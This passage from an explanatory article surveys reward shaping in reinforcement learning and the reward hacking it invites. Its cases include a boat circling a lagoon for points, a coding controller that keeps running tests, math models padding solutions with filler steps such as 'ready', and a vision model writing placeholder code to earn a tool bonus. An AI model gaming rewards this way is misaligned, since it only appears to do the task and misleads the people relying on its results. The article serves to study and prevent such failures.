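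The fix is to subtract as much reward for riding away as the agent earns for riding closer, so that a full lap earns nothing overall. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) tested both the problem and a fix on a simplified version of the task. The agent starts in one corner of a 20-by-20 grid and has up to 10,000 steps to reach the opposite corner, where it earns a reward. In one version, it also earns a point for every move right or down, the two directions that lead to the goal, and loses nothing for moving left or up.

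Across 50 runs of 100 attempts each, the agent with the extra points got worse as training went on. The discount factor was 0.99, so an agent standing next to the goal could collect about 50 points in discounted reward by stepping away and back forever. Finishing was better only if the goal was worth about 49 points or more.

The simplest fix here is a potential equal to the agent's column number plus its row number, so that the agent gains a point for each move right or down and loses one for each move left or up. Harutyunyan and colleagues mention this option but tested a more general method, which learns a potential from the designer's bonus during training. With it, the agent learned much faster than with no bonus. They also argue that the method leaves the best strategy unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with their other result that the extra reward equals the original bonus on average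 once the potential has settled, so the experiment is better evidence for the method than the proof is.

An unrepaired bonus did less harm in a second task than on the grid. The agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart, and it earned the bonus for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. The harm was presumably smaller because pushing that way is most of what balancing requires.

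### A boat race without a finish

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. The reward was the game's score, which players raise by hitting targets along the route. The game does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

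The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat hits them. It turned in a large circle, timing its laps to hit each target just as it reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored about 20% more on average than human players, and more than it could have by completing the course normally.

DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a step reward that changed the best strategy because it was not potential-based. This is correct, but the boat is a more extreme case than the bicycle, because the bicycle's designers added a step reward to a task with a goal, while OpenAI trained the boat on a score that already consisted mostly of step rewards.

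OpenAI suggested three remedies: learning from human demonstrations, asking people to rate attempts, and learning from many similar games that finishing is usually the goal. It did not report testing any of them on the boat. It warned that the third could go wrong, because an agent trained on games where leaving the road brings only a small penalty might also treat it as minor in a setting where it is more serious.

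Klassen's slides include a task that shows how to reward checkpoints safely. An agent on a grid has to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. If *n* is the number of flags collected so far, and *t* is an estimate of how many steps the goal would take without the detours, the potential is

$$\Phi = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

If *t* is 40, each new flag raises the potential by 8. Going back to an old flag adds nothing, because *n* stays the same. The equivalent for the boat would be to reward each target once, in the order they appear along the course.

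### A controller that kept running tests

A small recent experiment produced farming in a coding task. In an unreviewed 2026 report for a Stanford course, two students describe training a controller with about 7,000 parameters to repair short Python programs. At each step the controller picks one of eight actions, such as editing the program, writing a new test, running the tests or ending the attempt. A language model with 7 billion parameters, which the students did not train, writes the code and tests. An attempt lasts at most 20 steps.

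The students compared three rewards. The sparse version gives 1 point if the controller ends the attempt with all the visible tests passing. The cost-aware version also subtracts a small amount at the end for the tokens and test runs used. The shaped version starts from the sparse one and adds eight step rewards and penalties meant to encourage careful checking. They include 0.02 for running the tests after an edit, 0.05 for each test that stops failing, 0.05 for a new valid test, and 0.10 for a new test that catches an existing bug.

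| | Sparse | Cost-aware | Shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 29 held-out problems | 0.736 | 0.782 | 0.000 |
| Share of steps spent running tests | 8–9% | 8% | 31% |
| Share of steps that end the attempt | 15% | 19% | 4% |
| Average steps per attempt | 6.4 | 5.2 | 14.5 |
| Calls to the language model | 4.8 | 3.4 | 9.0 |

The success figures are averages over five training runs with different random seeds, excluding the extremes. Under the shaped reward, all five runs scored 0.0.

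It is less clear which bonus caused the collapse. The students had already limited the bonus for running tests to the first run after each edit, and the controllers collapsed anyway. That bonus is too small to explain the result by itself, since alternating edits and tests for 20 steps earns only 0.2, compared with 1 for a working program. Writing ten valid tests that each catch a bug could earn up to 1.5 before any penalty for redundant tests, and the tests can only keep catching the bug while the program is still broken.

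The bonus for tests that stop failing has the same flaw as the bicycle's reward. The only penalty for breaking the program is 0.05 for a syntax error, so a controller could repeatedly break the program and repair it, collecting the bonus each time. The shaped controllers probably didn't do this, because they edited less than the others. Removing the bonuses one at a time would have settled the question, but the students didn't do that.

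The score of zero may also exaggerate how bad these controllers were. During training they ended the attempt on 4% of steps, or about 0.6 times per attempt of 14.5 steps. But the students describe the evaluation runs as deterministic. If that means the controller always took its most probable action, a controller that merely favoured running tests would never have stopped to submit a program.

Neither of the other rewards did especially well. The language model solved 79% of the problems in a single call without any controller, so even the cost-aware controller used more than three times as many calls for about the same accuracy. The sparse reward barely changed the controller, whose choices were still close to random at the end of training. Training lasted only 4,000 steps per seed, so a longer run might have helped. The step rewards did change the controller's choices, as designers hope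 they will, but made them worse.

### Scoring each line of a solution

The bonuses in these cases followed fixed rules. A process reward model scores the quality of each step, so it should be harder to farm. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, using mathematics problems whose final answers a program can check.

They began with a language model of 1.5 billion parameters and trained it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method than GRPO. If a solution has K steps and the process reward model gives step *k* a score *s*ₖ between 0 and 1, the total reward is

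$$R = 5 \times \text{Correct} + (s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_K)$$

where Correct is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As in many versions of GRPO, a further term keeps the policy near its starting point.

Gao and colleagues labelled the steps automatically, without human labellers. They cut each solution off after every step, had a language model finish it eight times from that point, and labelled the step correct if any attempt reached the right answer. They then trained the process reward model to predict these labels.

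This standard is lenient, because a model with a 25% chance of finishing correctly from some point will succeed at least once in eight attempts 90% of the time. It also suggests why padding scores well. An empty step after a good one barely changes the chance of finishing correctly, so it tends to get the same label. The label marks whether the solution is still on track, and summing the labels turns this into a reward for each step.

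The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. In the first column the model always picks its most probable next token, and in the second it samples at random from its predictions.

| Reward | Most probable answer | Sampled answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Right answer only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Plus a model's estimate of whether the answer is right | 30.57% | 27.12% |
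| Plus summed step scores, after 1 pass through the data | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Plus clipped step scores | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Plus differenced step scores | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Plus step scores clipped, then differenced | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Adding up the step scores more than halved the model's accuracy on its most probable answer, leaving it well below where it started. Gao and colleagues report the result after one pass through the data because later passes did worse. In the third row, adding a learned model that estimates whether the final answer is right made no difference, probably because the reward already included the true result. This shows that using a learned scorer does not by itself cause the damage.

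The solutions had become long strings of very short steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. On one question asking for the tenth term of a sequence, the first five steps had headings such as "Understand pattern" and scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps contained little more than the word "ready" or "nothing" and scored 0.12 and 0.13. The total reward was 146.42. No step can score above 1 and a right answer adds only 5, so the solution must have had well over a hundred steps.

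Those low scores show that the process reward model could distinguish meaningless steps from useful ones fairly well. But even 0.12 is positive, and at that rate 42 meaningless steps earn more reward than a correct answer.

To check that the scorer was at fault, Gao and colleagues also padded correct solutions by hand. They added nonsense steps at the end, repeated a step from the middle, or repeated the last sentence. Solutions with the first two kinds of padding got far higher total scores than the originals, and deducting points for each step did not fix this. Averaging the step scores failed on the third kind, because repeating a sentence that scores well raises the average.

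### Clipping, differencing and taking the worst step

The first repair that Gao and colleagues propose is *clipping*. The designer picks a threshold η, subtracts it from every score, and replaces anything above zero with zero:

$$r_k = \min(s_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the five opening steps of the sequence solution earn 0 each, and the "ready" step loses 0.38. Padding can no longer earn points, and low-scoring padding loses them. But the same is true of every other step, so a model could avoid losses by writing fewer steps, which may be a disadvantage on hard problems where some steps are bound to look doubtful.

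The second repair, *differencing*, gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The last step earns nothing beyond the reward for the answer, and the one before it keeps its full score:

$$r_k = \begin{cases} s_k - s_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ s_k & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

For a solution of five steps, the rewards add up to

$$(s_1 - s_2) + (s_2 - s_3) + (s_3 - s_4) + s_4 + 0 = s_1$$

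The sum telescopes to the first score, as in potential-based shaping. A hundred more steps would add a hundred more pairs that cancel.

The two methods are closely related, but they leave different terms when the step scores are added up. Shaping with a potential leaves only the starting potential, which the agent can't influence. Differencing leaves the score of the first step, which the agent can influence because it writes that step. Differencing therefore lacks the theorem's guarantee, though it does guarantee that the step scores never add up to more than 1.

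With differencing, the total step reward depends only on the first step, but PPO can still learn from the others because it credits each step only with rewards from that step onward. The step rewards add up to *s*₃ from step 3 onward and *s*₄ from step 4 onward. Each step is therefore credited with its own score plus the reward for the final answer, regardless of the later steps' scores. Basic GRPO doesn't credit steps separately, so differencing would reward only a good opening step.

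The model still has one incentive to pad its solutions. A step that continues the solution gets its score as credit, but the step that ends it gets no credit. So whenever the model could stop, adding an empty step that scores 0.12 gets it 0.12 more credit than stopping. Clipping first removes this incentive because clipped scores are never above zero. That might be why the combination gave the best accuracy on the most probable answer, though the differences are small.

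A third repair scores a solution by its worst step. PURE, a training method from 2025, uses this *minimum-form* credit in place of the sum. The credit for step *k* is the lowest score from that step onward:

$$G_k = \min(s_k, s_{k+1}, \dots, s_K)$$

When a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, adding a step can lower the score or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. Two steps at 0.9 therefore score higher than ten steps at 0.2, whereas a sum would favor the ten steps, 2.0 to 1.8.

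The next table applies each rule to an invented solution with three steps that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. The padded versions have twenty extra steps before the last original step. The figures exclude the reward for a right answer.

| Rule | No padding | 20 empty steps scoring 0.6 | 20 repeated steps scoring 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.6 | 14.6 | 21.6 |
| Average | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Clipped at 0.7 | 0 | −2.0 | 0 |
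| Differenced | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Only the sum and the average reward padding. None of the last three rules penalizes the repeated steps in the right-hand column, so if a model already repeats itself, something else would have to discourage the repetition. The minimum can also give a correct solution a low score because the scorer misjudges a single step, and it ranks a solution with one vague step that scores 0.95 above a careful solution whose weakest step scores 0.8.

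### Training for too long against the same scorer

A process reward model learns from solutions that an existing model wrote. Training then pushes the policy toward whatever gets high scores, including text unlike anything the reward model was trained on, where its scores are least reliable. Past a certain point, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which is called *over-optimisation*.

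Gao and colleagues tried normalising the step scores the way DeepSeekMath does. After two passes through the data, the model solved 29.66% of the MATH problems, slightly fewer than a model rewarded only for right answers. After five passes, it solved 12.36%. Normalising doesn't remove the incentive to pad solutions, because steps that score above average still add reward and a model can write more of them.

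The code-repair controllers followed a similar course. On a sample of ten problems, four of the five seeds reached a success rate of 0.8 to 0.9 around the ninth of 62 updates. By the 29th update, all five were at zero and stayed there. The step rewards in that experiment were fixed rules, so a policy can over-optimise a reward even without a learned scorer. A developer who stopped either run early would have seen a reasonable result and might have concluded that the reward was safe.

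The step scores helped a little after Gao and colleagues repaired them. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the table, rewarding only right answers raised accuracy on the most probable answer by 5.68 points, and adding the clipped and differenced step scores raised it by another 0.86. An accuracy near 30% on 5,000 problems has a standard error of about 0.65 points, so a 0.86-point gain on one model is weak evidence.

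The comparison across six models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters each, is more convincing. On MATH, adding step scores to the outcome reward improved the accuracy of sampled answers for all six models, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The accuracy of the most probable answer improved for five models and got slightly worse for one. On GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, the gain for sampled answers ranged from 0 to 0.83 points.

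Gao and colleagues also measured how often a model got at least one right answer in 16 attempts at a MATH problem. The step scores changed this rate by between −0.2 and +0.4 points. They seem to have made the models more consistent on problems they could already solve sometimes, but to have done little for problems they could not solve at all. Yet the main reason for wanting step rewards is to help with hard problems, where every attempt fails and the outcome reward gives no signal.

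Gao and colleagues note that in earlier research, reward models had a better record for choosing among finished answers than for training. Picking the best of 16 solutions tests the reward model on only those 16, all from a policy that has not adapted to it. The training runs produced 8,192 solutions per batch for the smaller models and 32,768 for the larger ones, and rewarded the policy for whatever the reward model overrated.

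## Experiments that pay for searching and tool use

A line of mathematical reasoning is only text, but a search or tool call brings back something from outside, such as a web page, a cropped image or an error message. A designer can therefore reward the call itself, the quality of what it returns, or how much it adds to what the agent already had. Each reward has an easiest way to earn it, and in some experiments the researchers saw their agents use it. In others they only suspected that agents would, and built in a safeguard.

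### Bonuses for making a call

In *ReZero*, Dao and Le (2025) trained a search agent with the shrinking retry bonus described earlier. The easiest way to collect the bonus would be to start with a poor query and keep rewording it. Even if the agent did some of this, it still answered many more questions correctly than a baseline, with a reported accuracy of 46.88% compared with 25%. But accuracy doesn't measure how many of the retries were useful. The ceiling on the total bonus may also have limited any harm from needless retries.

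An agent that searches more is not necessarily farming. *DeepDiver* (2025) trained search agents with 7 billion parameters on the open web, and the number of searches rose together with the reward, as did accuracy. The agent built on Qwen2.5-7B scored 37.6% on the WebPuzzle benchmark, ten points higher than before reinforcement learning. A copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained to imitate the larger model DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.8%.

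Agents that work with images provide clearer evidence of farming. DeepEyes, a model that uses tools to inspect pictures, earns a bonus that *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes as

$$R_{\text{tool}} = \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{answer}} > 0.5] \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{number of calls} > 0]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The bonus counts only when the answer is right, but it doesn't depend on what the call did. The easiest way to earn it is to make one call of any kind on a question the model can already answer.

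*DeepEyesV2* (2025) reports almost exactly that from an attempt to teach Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, to write Python code for examining images. Without a bonus, the model occasionally wrote code early in training, much of it broken, then gradually stopped and answered directly. With the DeepEyes bonus, it wrote working code at first. As training continued, it settled on exactly one block of code per question (a second would have earned nothing), and that block typically contained only placeholder comments.

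Neither the run with a bonus nor the run without one produced useful tool use. The developers concluded that the model needed to learn from examples of good tool use before any reinforcement learning.

*S1-VL* (2026), which presents a model for scientific images, added a bonus of this kind to fix an earlier reward. That reward gave full marks for tool use to attempts that made no calls, and the model learned never to call a tool. The revised score was zero for no calls, full marks for one call and less for each further call, with a bonus for making at least one. The paper reports that the model no longer stops using tools. But one call of any kind now scores highest, as it did under the DeepEyes bonus, and a stable training curve wouldn't show whether that call does anything.

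In *FaithEyes* (2026), the model made almost no tool calls when the bonus for making them also required a right answer. A separate reward for calls that ran and helped kept it using its tools.

Leaving out the bonus doesn't guarantee meaningful calls either. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes "tool-call hacking", in which search agents rewarded for correctly formatted calls and right answers do well on both without basing their reasoning on what the searches returned. For example, an agent that already remembers an answer can run a search and ignore the results.

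### Rewards for finding the right documents

A designer who knows which documents are relevant to a question can reward finding them, regardless of the number of searches. *SAGE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a model that rewrites a user's query before it goes to a search engine. The reward is a standard retrieval score between 0 and 1, which is higher when relevant documents rank nearer the top of the first ten results. The model writes one query per question, so it can't add extra steps, and the easiest thing it can do is return the query unchanged.

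Wang and colleagues observed this copying when they reproduced two earlier methods. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one document, the users' original queries scored 0.663. Rewrites by the untrained model, Qwen3-4B, scored 0.637, so the average rewrite lowered the reward at the start of training. One of the earlier methods also told the model to keep the original query if it couldn't find a better one. On NFCorpus, a medical collection, a model trained with the other method scored 0.3676 and the original queries scored 0.3677, as one would expect if the model had learned to leave queries unchanged.

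They then tried two remedies on HotpotQA:

| Set-up | Retrieval score | Share of queries changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt allows keeping the query | 0.671 | 50.9% |
| Prompt encourages rewriting | 0.694 | 95.1% |
| The same, plus a penalty for copying | 0.692 | 99.8% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the new prompt. The penalty got the model to change almost every query, but the score fell slightly, perhaps because some queries were already as good as they could be. The penalty also applies only to exact copies, so a model could avoid it by changing a single word.

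Wang and colleagues call the copying reward hacking, but good rewrites scored higher than copies. Unlike with the DeepEyes bonus, the best strategy under this reward was therefore the one the researchers wanted, but training got stuck before reaching it.

An agent that searches several times per question has a different shortcut. Hao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *DynaSearcher*, reward *recall*, the share of the relevant documents that the agent has found:

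$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant documents found}}{\text{all relevant documents}}$$

Another search never loses a document that the agent has already found, so the agent can only gain recall by searching for longer. Hao and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty. With their settings, the extra reward is

$$r = 0.5 \times (\text{recall} - P), \qquad P = \max(-0.2,\ 1 - 0.9^{\,t-i})$$

where *t* is the number of searches the agent made and *i* is the number of steps the question needs, according to the dataset. On a two-step question, the penalty P is 0 for two searches, 0.19 for four and 0.65 for twelve. Finding the second of two documents raises recall by 0.5, so it is still worth up to six extra searches. Once the agent has both documents, another search only loses reward. The formula has a small flaw at the other end, where an agent that never searches earns 0.1 for its restraint.

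Hao and colleagues added the penalty as a precaution and don't report an agent that farmed recall. Adding recall and the penalty together raised the average F1 score, which measures word overlap between the given and correct answers, from 53.9 to 58.9 on the datasets used in training and from 34.3 to 38.8 on other datasets. Because they added both terms at once, the experiment can't show whether the penalty was necessary.

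Instead of charging for each extra item, a designer can discount successes that are likely to come from luck. Repantis and colleagues do this for an agent that chooses how many of N tools to put on a shortlist. If only one tool is right, a random shortlist of K tools includes it with probability K/N, and the reward for including it is

$$r = -\log_2\frac{K}{N}$$

With 500 tools, a successful shortlist of 3 earns a reward of about 7.4, one of 100 earns 2.3, and listing every tool earns 0. On a benchmark with 370 tools, the agent's shortlists averaged 7.4 tools and contained the right one 90.3% of the time, compared with 90.8% for a fixed shortlist of 50.

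A simpler reward that also shrinks for longer lists did almost as well there, at 88.9%. On another benchmark, the simpler reward made the agent stop too early and find only 47.6% of the right tools, compared with 61.9% for the chance-corrected reward. A fixed shortlist of five tools did better than both, finding 64.7%.

### Rewards only for improvement

Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Programming Vision*, trained a model to write code that rotates, flips and crops images. A typical task shows a photograph on its side and asks about a line of tiny text. For each crop, they measure its overlap *q* with the region that contains the text, and reward only the improvement over the best crop so far:

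$$r_t = \max\left(0,\ q_t - \max_{u<t} q_u\right)$$

If four crops have overlaps of 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, they receive rewards of 0.3, 0.2, 0 and 0.2. The total is 0.7, the overlap of the best crop, and it cannot exceed 1 however many crops the agent makes. This is close to potential-based shaping with the best overlap so far as the potential, except that the final potential is not subtracted at the end. The agent therefore still gets some reward for a crop that is better than the question requires.

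Agents exploited this during training. Guo and colleagues describe attempts where the model kept cropping to gain slightly more overlap, long after it had the answer, and others where it rotated images that were already upright. A separate one-time bonus for the correct rotation led the model to try 90, 180 and 270 degrees in turn. In one example, the model turned the image the right way up on its first call, then kept calling tools, spoiled the image and gave a wrong answer. The later rotations couldn't earn the bonus again, so it's more likely that the model had made a habit of trying every rotation, which earns the bonus whenever it can't tell which way up the image is.

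The researchers added these safeguards in response to behaviour they had seen. The safeguards deduct 0.5 if the model makes at least two more calls than the task requires, rotates or flips an image that needs no tools, or bases a right answer on a crop that missed the text. The table shows accuracy with and without these parts of the reward on three of the tests they used.

| Training | Rotated or flipped images with tiny text | Small details in large images | Mirrored charts |
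|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 18.1 | 74.6 | 19.5 |
| Full reward | 60.1 | 83.7 | 30.1 |
| Without step rewards | 50.7 | 78.5 | 28.9 |
| Without penalties | 55.9 | 71.2 | 24.3 |

The step rewards helped on every test when combined with the penalties. Without the penalties, the model did worse on small details than it had before training. Step rewards without penalties beat penalties without step rewards on three of the six tests and lost on the other three.

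Guo and colleagues also reward the use of tools that nobody listed as necessary, such as adjusting the contrast. Within a group of eight attempts, they compare those that used such a tool with those that didn't. If the attempts with the tool were right more often, and at most one attempt without it was right, each correct attempt with the tool receives a reward equal to the difference in accuracy.

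Groups of eight are so small that attempts using a useless tool can earn this bonus by luck. Suppose every attempt has a 25% chance of success, and four of the eight use a tool that makes no difference. Those four still earn the bonus about 33% of the time, and there is no penalty when they do worse than the others.

Another bonus rewards the use of any optional tool in a correct attempt. Guo and colleagues present a rising curve of successful optional tool use as evidence that the model discovers helpful tools, but a model that slightly brightened every image before answering would produce the same curve. *ToolVision* (2026) more cautiously compares attempts with and without tools on each question before reinforcement learning starts, then rewards tool use only on questions where the tools helped.

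### Rewards for new evidence

In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) apply the improvement-only rule to searching and make the most careful case for step rewards. They built 14,000 questions by linking facts from Wikipedia, so they knew which passages supported each part of the answer. They then trained Qwen3-4B on these questions with GRPO, using five attempts per question.

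In one question, the agent has to name the dynasty of the father of the king who ruled Burma from 1171 to 1174. It must identify the king, then his father, then the dynasty. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a search finds evidence for the king and the dynasty but not the father. This search scores two thirds on their main measure, *coverage*, and one third on a stricter version, which doesn't count the dynasty until the agent has found the father. A third measure, *answer match*, only checks whether the retrieved text contains the correct answer.

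All three measures reward a search only for how much it improves on the previous best, so finding the same passage twice adds no reward. An agent can still exploit coverage by searching for everything even loosely related to the question, since there is no penalty for extra searches. Answer match is easier to exploit, because the agent can put its guess into the query, and if the guess is right, the results will probably contain it. Huang and colleagues don't report seeing either behaviour, but they do note that the answer can turn up in an unrelated passage.

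They compared two ways of using these measures. One adds a quarter of their total to the trajectory's reward, so GRPO spreads the credit over every token. The other gives extra credit only to the words of the query that found the evidence. They set the size of this credit by comparing each search with the searches that other attempts made at the same point. If only one of five attempts finds something new with its second search, that search gets +1.79 and the other four get −0.45, before weighting. An empty search can therefore lose credit even without an explicit penalty for searching.

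| Reward added to the answer reward | Average F1 over seven test sets |
|---|---|
| None | 51.25 |
| Coverage, for the whole trajectory | 52.64 |
| Coverage, for the search that earned it | 54.34 |
| Strict coverage, for the whole trajectory | 52.82 |
| Strict coverage, for the search that earned it | 52.96 |
| Answer match, for the search that earned it | 53.51 |

The test sets have 3,197 questions in total, so each average has a standard error of up to about 0.9 points. The smaller differences may be noise, but the 3-point gain from coverage is less likely to be.

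Another test shows that the credit has to go to the right search. Huang and colleagues shuffled the credits among the five attempts. The total stayed the same, but a search could get credit for another attempt's discovery. The score fell to 52.22 with coverage and to 50.39 with answer match, which is below the score with no step reward.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, most of the benefit of the coverage credit came from questions where the answer reward already gave some signal. When they kept the credit only in groups whose answers had different scores, F1 was 54.02, nearly as high as when they kept it in all groups. When they kept it only in groups whose answers had tied scores, F1 was 52.07. This is surprising because the usual argument for step rewards is that they break ties in groups where every attempt fails. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because both restrictions also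 reduce the total amount of credit.

The agent showed no sign of farming. On 1,200 separate questions, average coverage rose from 27.5% to 32.0% while searches per question rose only from 2.45 to 2.55, so each search found more on average. The number of questions where the agent found none of the evidence fell from 616 to 551. At the same level of coverage, though, its answers weren't consistently better, so the reward seems to have taught the agent to find more evidence but not to use it better.

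Other results are mixed. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jin and colleagues that found limited gains from rewarding intermediate retrieval. Some newer methods stay closer to the outcome. For example, STAMP credits the action that first turned up a piece of cited evidence, but the credit can't turn a negative advantage into a positive one. BiCAA comes closest to rewarding information gain, since it measures how much more answerable a question becomes after each search.

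### What a reward for the answer can teach

Agents rewarded only for the final answer evidently learn a good deal about searching, which makes them a serious baseline. The best known is Search-R1 (Jin and colleagues, 2025), which rewards an exact match with the correct answer. In *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) retrained it under their own conditions and tested it on seven sets of questions. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it got 32.7% of answers right on average, compared with 19.7% for Search-o1, a method that has a model search repeatedly without any training. With 7 billion parameters, the figures were 37.6% and 20.7%.

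Adding step rewards did not reliably improve on this. Xu and colleagues had a language model grade each search against principles such as relevance and consistency. The 7-billion-parameter agent averaged between 32.6% and 34.9% with three ready-made graders, always lower than Search-R1. It averaged 40.0% with a grader that Xu and colleagues had trained for the purpose.

Their grader was only slightly more accurate than the untrained model it was built from. On a test with right-or-wrong labels for each step, it was correct 61.3% of the time, compared with 59.0% for the untrained model. The larger difference was that it almost always produced a usable score, while the ready-made language models failed to do so in 10% to 30% of cases. Some of the harm from step rewards may therefore come from unusable scores rather than from agents exploiting the rewards.

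The way they combined the rewards also mattered. If the grader gives a search a score *s* between 0 and 1, and *o* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the search earns

$$r = s + o - 1$$

A search that scores 0.8 thus earns 0.8 if the final answer is right and −0.2 if it is wrong. If the agent is right with probability *p*, a search that scores *s* earns *s* + *p* − 1 on average, which is positive only when *s* + *p* exceeds 1. On an easy question, an agent could still raise its reward by adding unnecessary searches that score reasonably well. Xu and colleagues didn't see this happen; the number of valid searches rose early in training and then settled at one per question.

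On three of the test sets, the smaller agent averaged 49.1% with this formula. With the raw step scores, it averaged 38.4%, below Search-R1's 42.9%.

The case for finer rewards is stronger when an agent has to choose among many tools and fill in their arguments. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, compared many reward designs and concluded that matching the final answer is too coarse a signal to learn from. For example, if an agent calls the right weather tool with the right city but the wrong date, an all-or-nothing reward gives it zero, the same as an agent that called a calculator instead.

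Qian and colleagues instead compare each call with a reference call. *ToolSample* (2025) describes their scheme as giving separate rewards for the correct format, tool name, argument names and argument values. The weather agent then gets a reward for every part except the date.

The easiest way to earn part of this reward is to name the right tool and guess the rest. But an agent that does this has at least learned which tool to use, and it can't earn more by making extra calls, because the reference call limits how many values can earn reward. Some developers don't think partial credit is necessary. *MATCH* (2026) cites Tool-N1, which keeps an all-or-nothing reward.

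### How much an agent can earn by guessing

The difference between rewarding results and rewarding activity doesn't fully explain which rewards worked. Guo and colleagues rewarded results, capped the total and rewarded each improvement only once, but their agent still farmed the reward until they added penalties. Huang and colleagues used the same rule of rewarding only improvements, without penalizing extra searches, and their agent searched barely more than before.

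A likely reason is that the experiments differ in how much reward an agent can get by guessing. Guo and colleagues' tasks use only five rotations and flips, so an agent can find the right one by trying them all, without looking at the picture. Huang and colleagues' search engine returns three passages out of 29 million, so a random query has almost no chance of finding the right one. When the model can already answer the question, it needs no luck to get the DeepEyes bonus, and it did only the minimum needed to get it. A designer can check for this before training by measuring how much reward an agent would get from random calls. For tool shortlists, the chance that such an agent succeeds is K/N, the ratio that Repantis and colleagues use.

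The retry bonus doesn't fit this explanation, because accuracy rose even though an agent can earn the bonus without any skill. If the baseline agent tended to give up after one failed search, even careless retries would sometimes have found the answer. In that case, a bonus for activity may help while the agent does too little and do harm once it does enough.

Rewards that are hard to earn by guessing usually need an answer key. Huang and colleagues had to build their questions around known passages, Hao and colleagues needed lists of relevant documents, and Qian and colleagues needed reference tool calls. Open-ended research tasks have no such key, so a developer must either trust a grader to score the steps or reward only the final report and penalize the agent for its searches.

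## Experiments that charge for effort

An agent whose reward depends only on the final answer can still search more than it needs to. There is no penalty for searching, so an extra search is worthwhile if it has any chance of helping. GRPO adds to the problem because it makes everything in a successful attempt more likely, including searches that contributed nothing.

In *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B to answer questions with a Wikipedia search engine, rewarding it for exactly matching the correct answer. Over 300 training steps, the number of searches per batch rose from about 320 to over 370, and the average response grew from about 2,300 tokens to over 2,500.

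They also took questions that the agent had answered correctly with at most two searches at step 20, and rechecked them at step 240. The agent now searched more, and some of its answers had become wrong after a misleading search result. This is weaker evidence than the totals per batch, because an attempt selected for being right with few searches was probably lucky, and a repeat would tend to use more searches and be wrong more often even if the agent hadn't changed.

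The agent trained with an outcome reward also didn't search more than the original model. On *multi-hop* questions, which need facts from more than one document, it made 3.16 searches per question, compared with 3.43 for the original model when Chen, Zong and colleagues only prompted it to search.

The waste is clearer on easy questions. In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO to use a search engine and a Python interpreter. Before training and without tools, the model solved 90.2% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. The trained agent made 1.08 tool calls per problem and solved 90.8%, so most of those calls probably made no difference. The original model also made 1.08 calls per problem when prompted to use tools, so training didn't cause the unnecessary calls, but the outcome reward provided no incentive to reduce them.

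### Letting the agent try without tools

Chen, Zong and colleagues' remedy, AKBE, adds imitation to ordinary GRPO training and leaves the reward unchanged. For each training question, the agent makes 16 attempts with the search engine and 8 without it. If any attempts without searching are correct, the agent trains to imitate one of those correct attempts. If only attempts with searching are correct, it imitates the correct one with the fewest searches. The imitation has a weight of only 0.05 relative to the GRPO training.

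With Qwen3-4B, AKBE raised accuracy by an average of 1.85 points across seven question sets and cut the number of searches by 18%. The largest gain was 4.8 points on Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, so that gain amounts to six more correct answers. The average gain on the other six sets was about 1.4 points.

The method works only because it also teaches the agent when to search. When Chen, Zong and colleagues removed the examples of necessary searches, the agent's searches per multi-hop question fell from 2.60 to 2.15, but its accuracy fell to 43.6%, below the 45.4% of ordinary GRPO.

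AKBE's test of whether a question needs a search is lenient, because one right answer in eight attempts from memory is enough to count the question as not needing one. In the invented task, three searches raise the chance of being right from 30% to 70%, but at least one of eight attempts from memory would still be right 94% of the time. AKBE would then nearly always give the agent an example of not searching. Most of the real questions were less ambiguous. Early in training, of the questions that the agent could answer from memory, it got 18% right only once in eight attempts and 63% right at least four times.

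Chen, Zong and colleagues also tried giving the agent examples to avoid, choosing failed or inefficient attempts with the most searches. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after step 150. They attribute the collapse to the agent learning to avoid searching in general, because the good and bad examples both contained searches.

### Rewarding solved sub-tasks per call

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, compared three rewards while keeping the starting model, the data and the training method the same. Their tasks consist of several smaller questions, each with a known answer. The agent has tools that can supply these answers, mixed with irrelevant ones. If a task has *n* sub-tasks and the agent solves *k* of them in *c* calls, the rewards are

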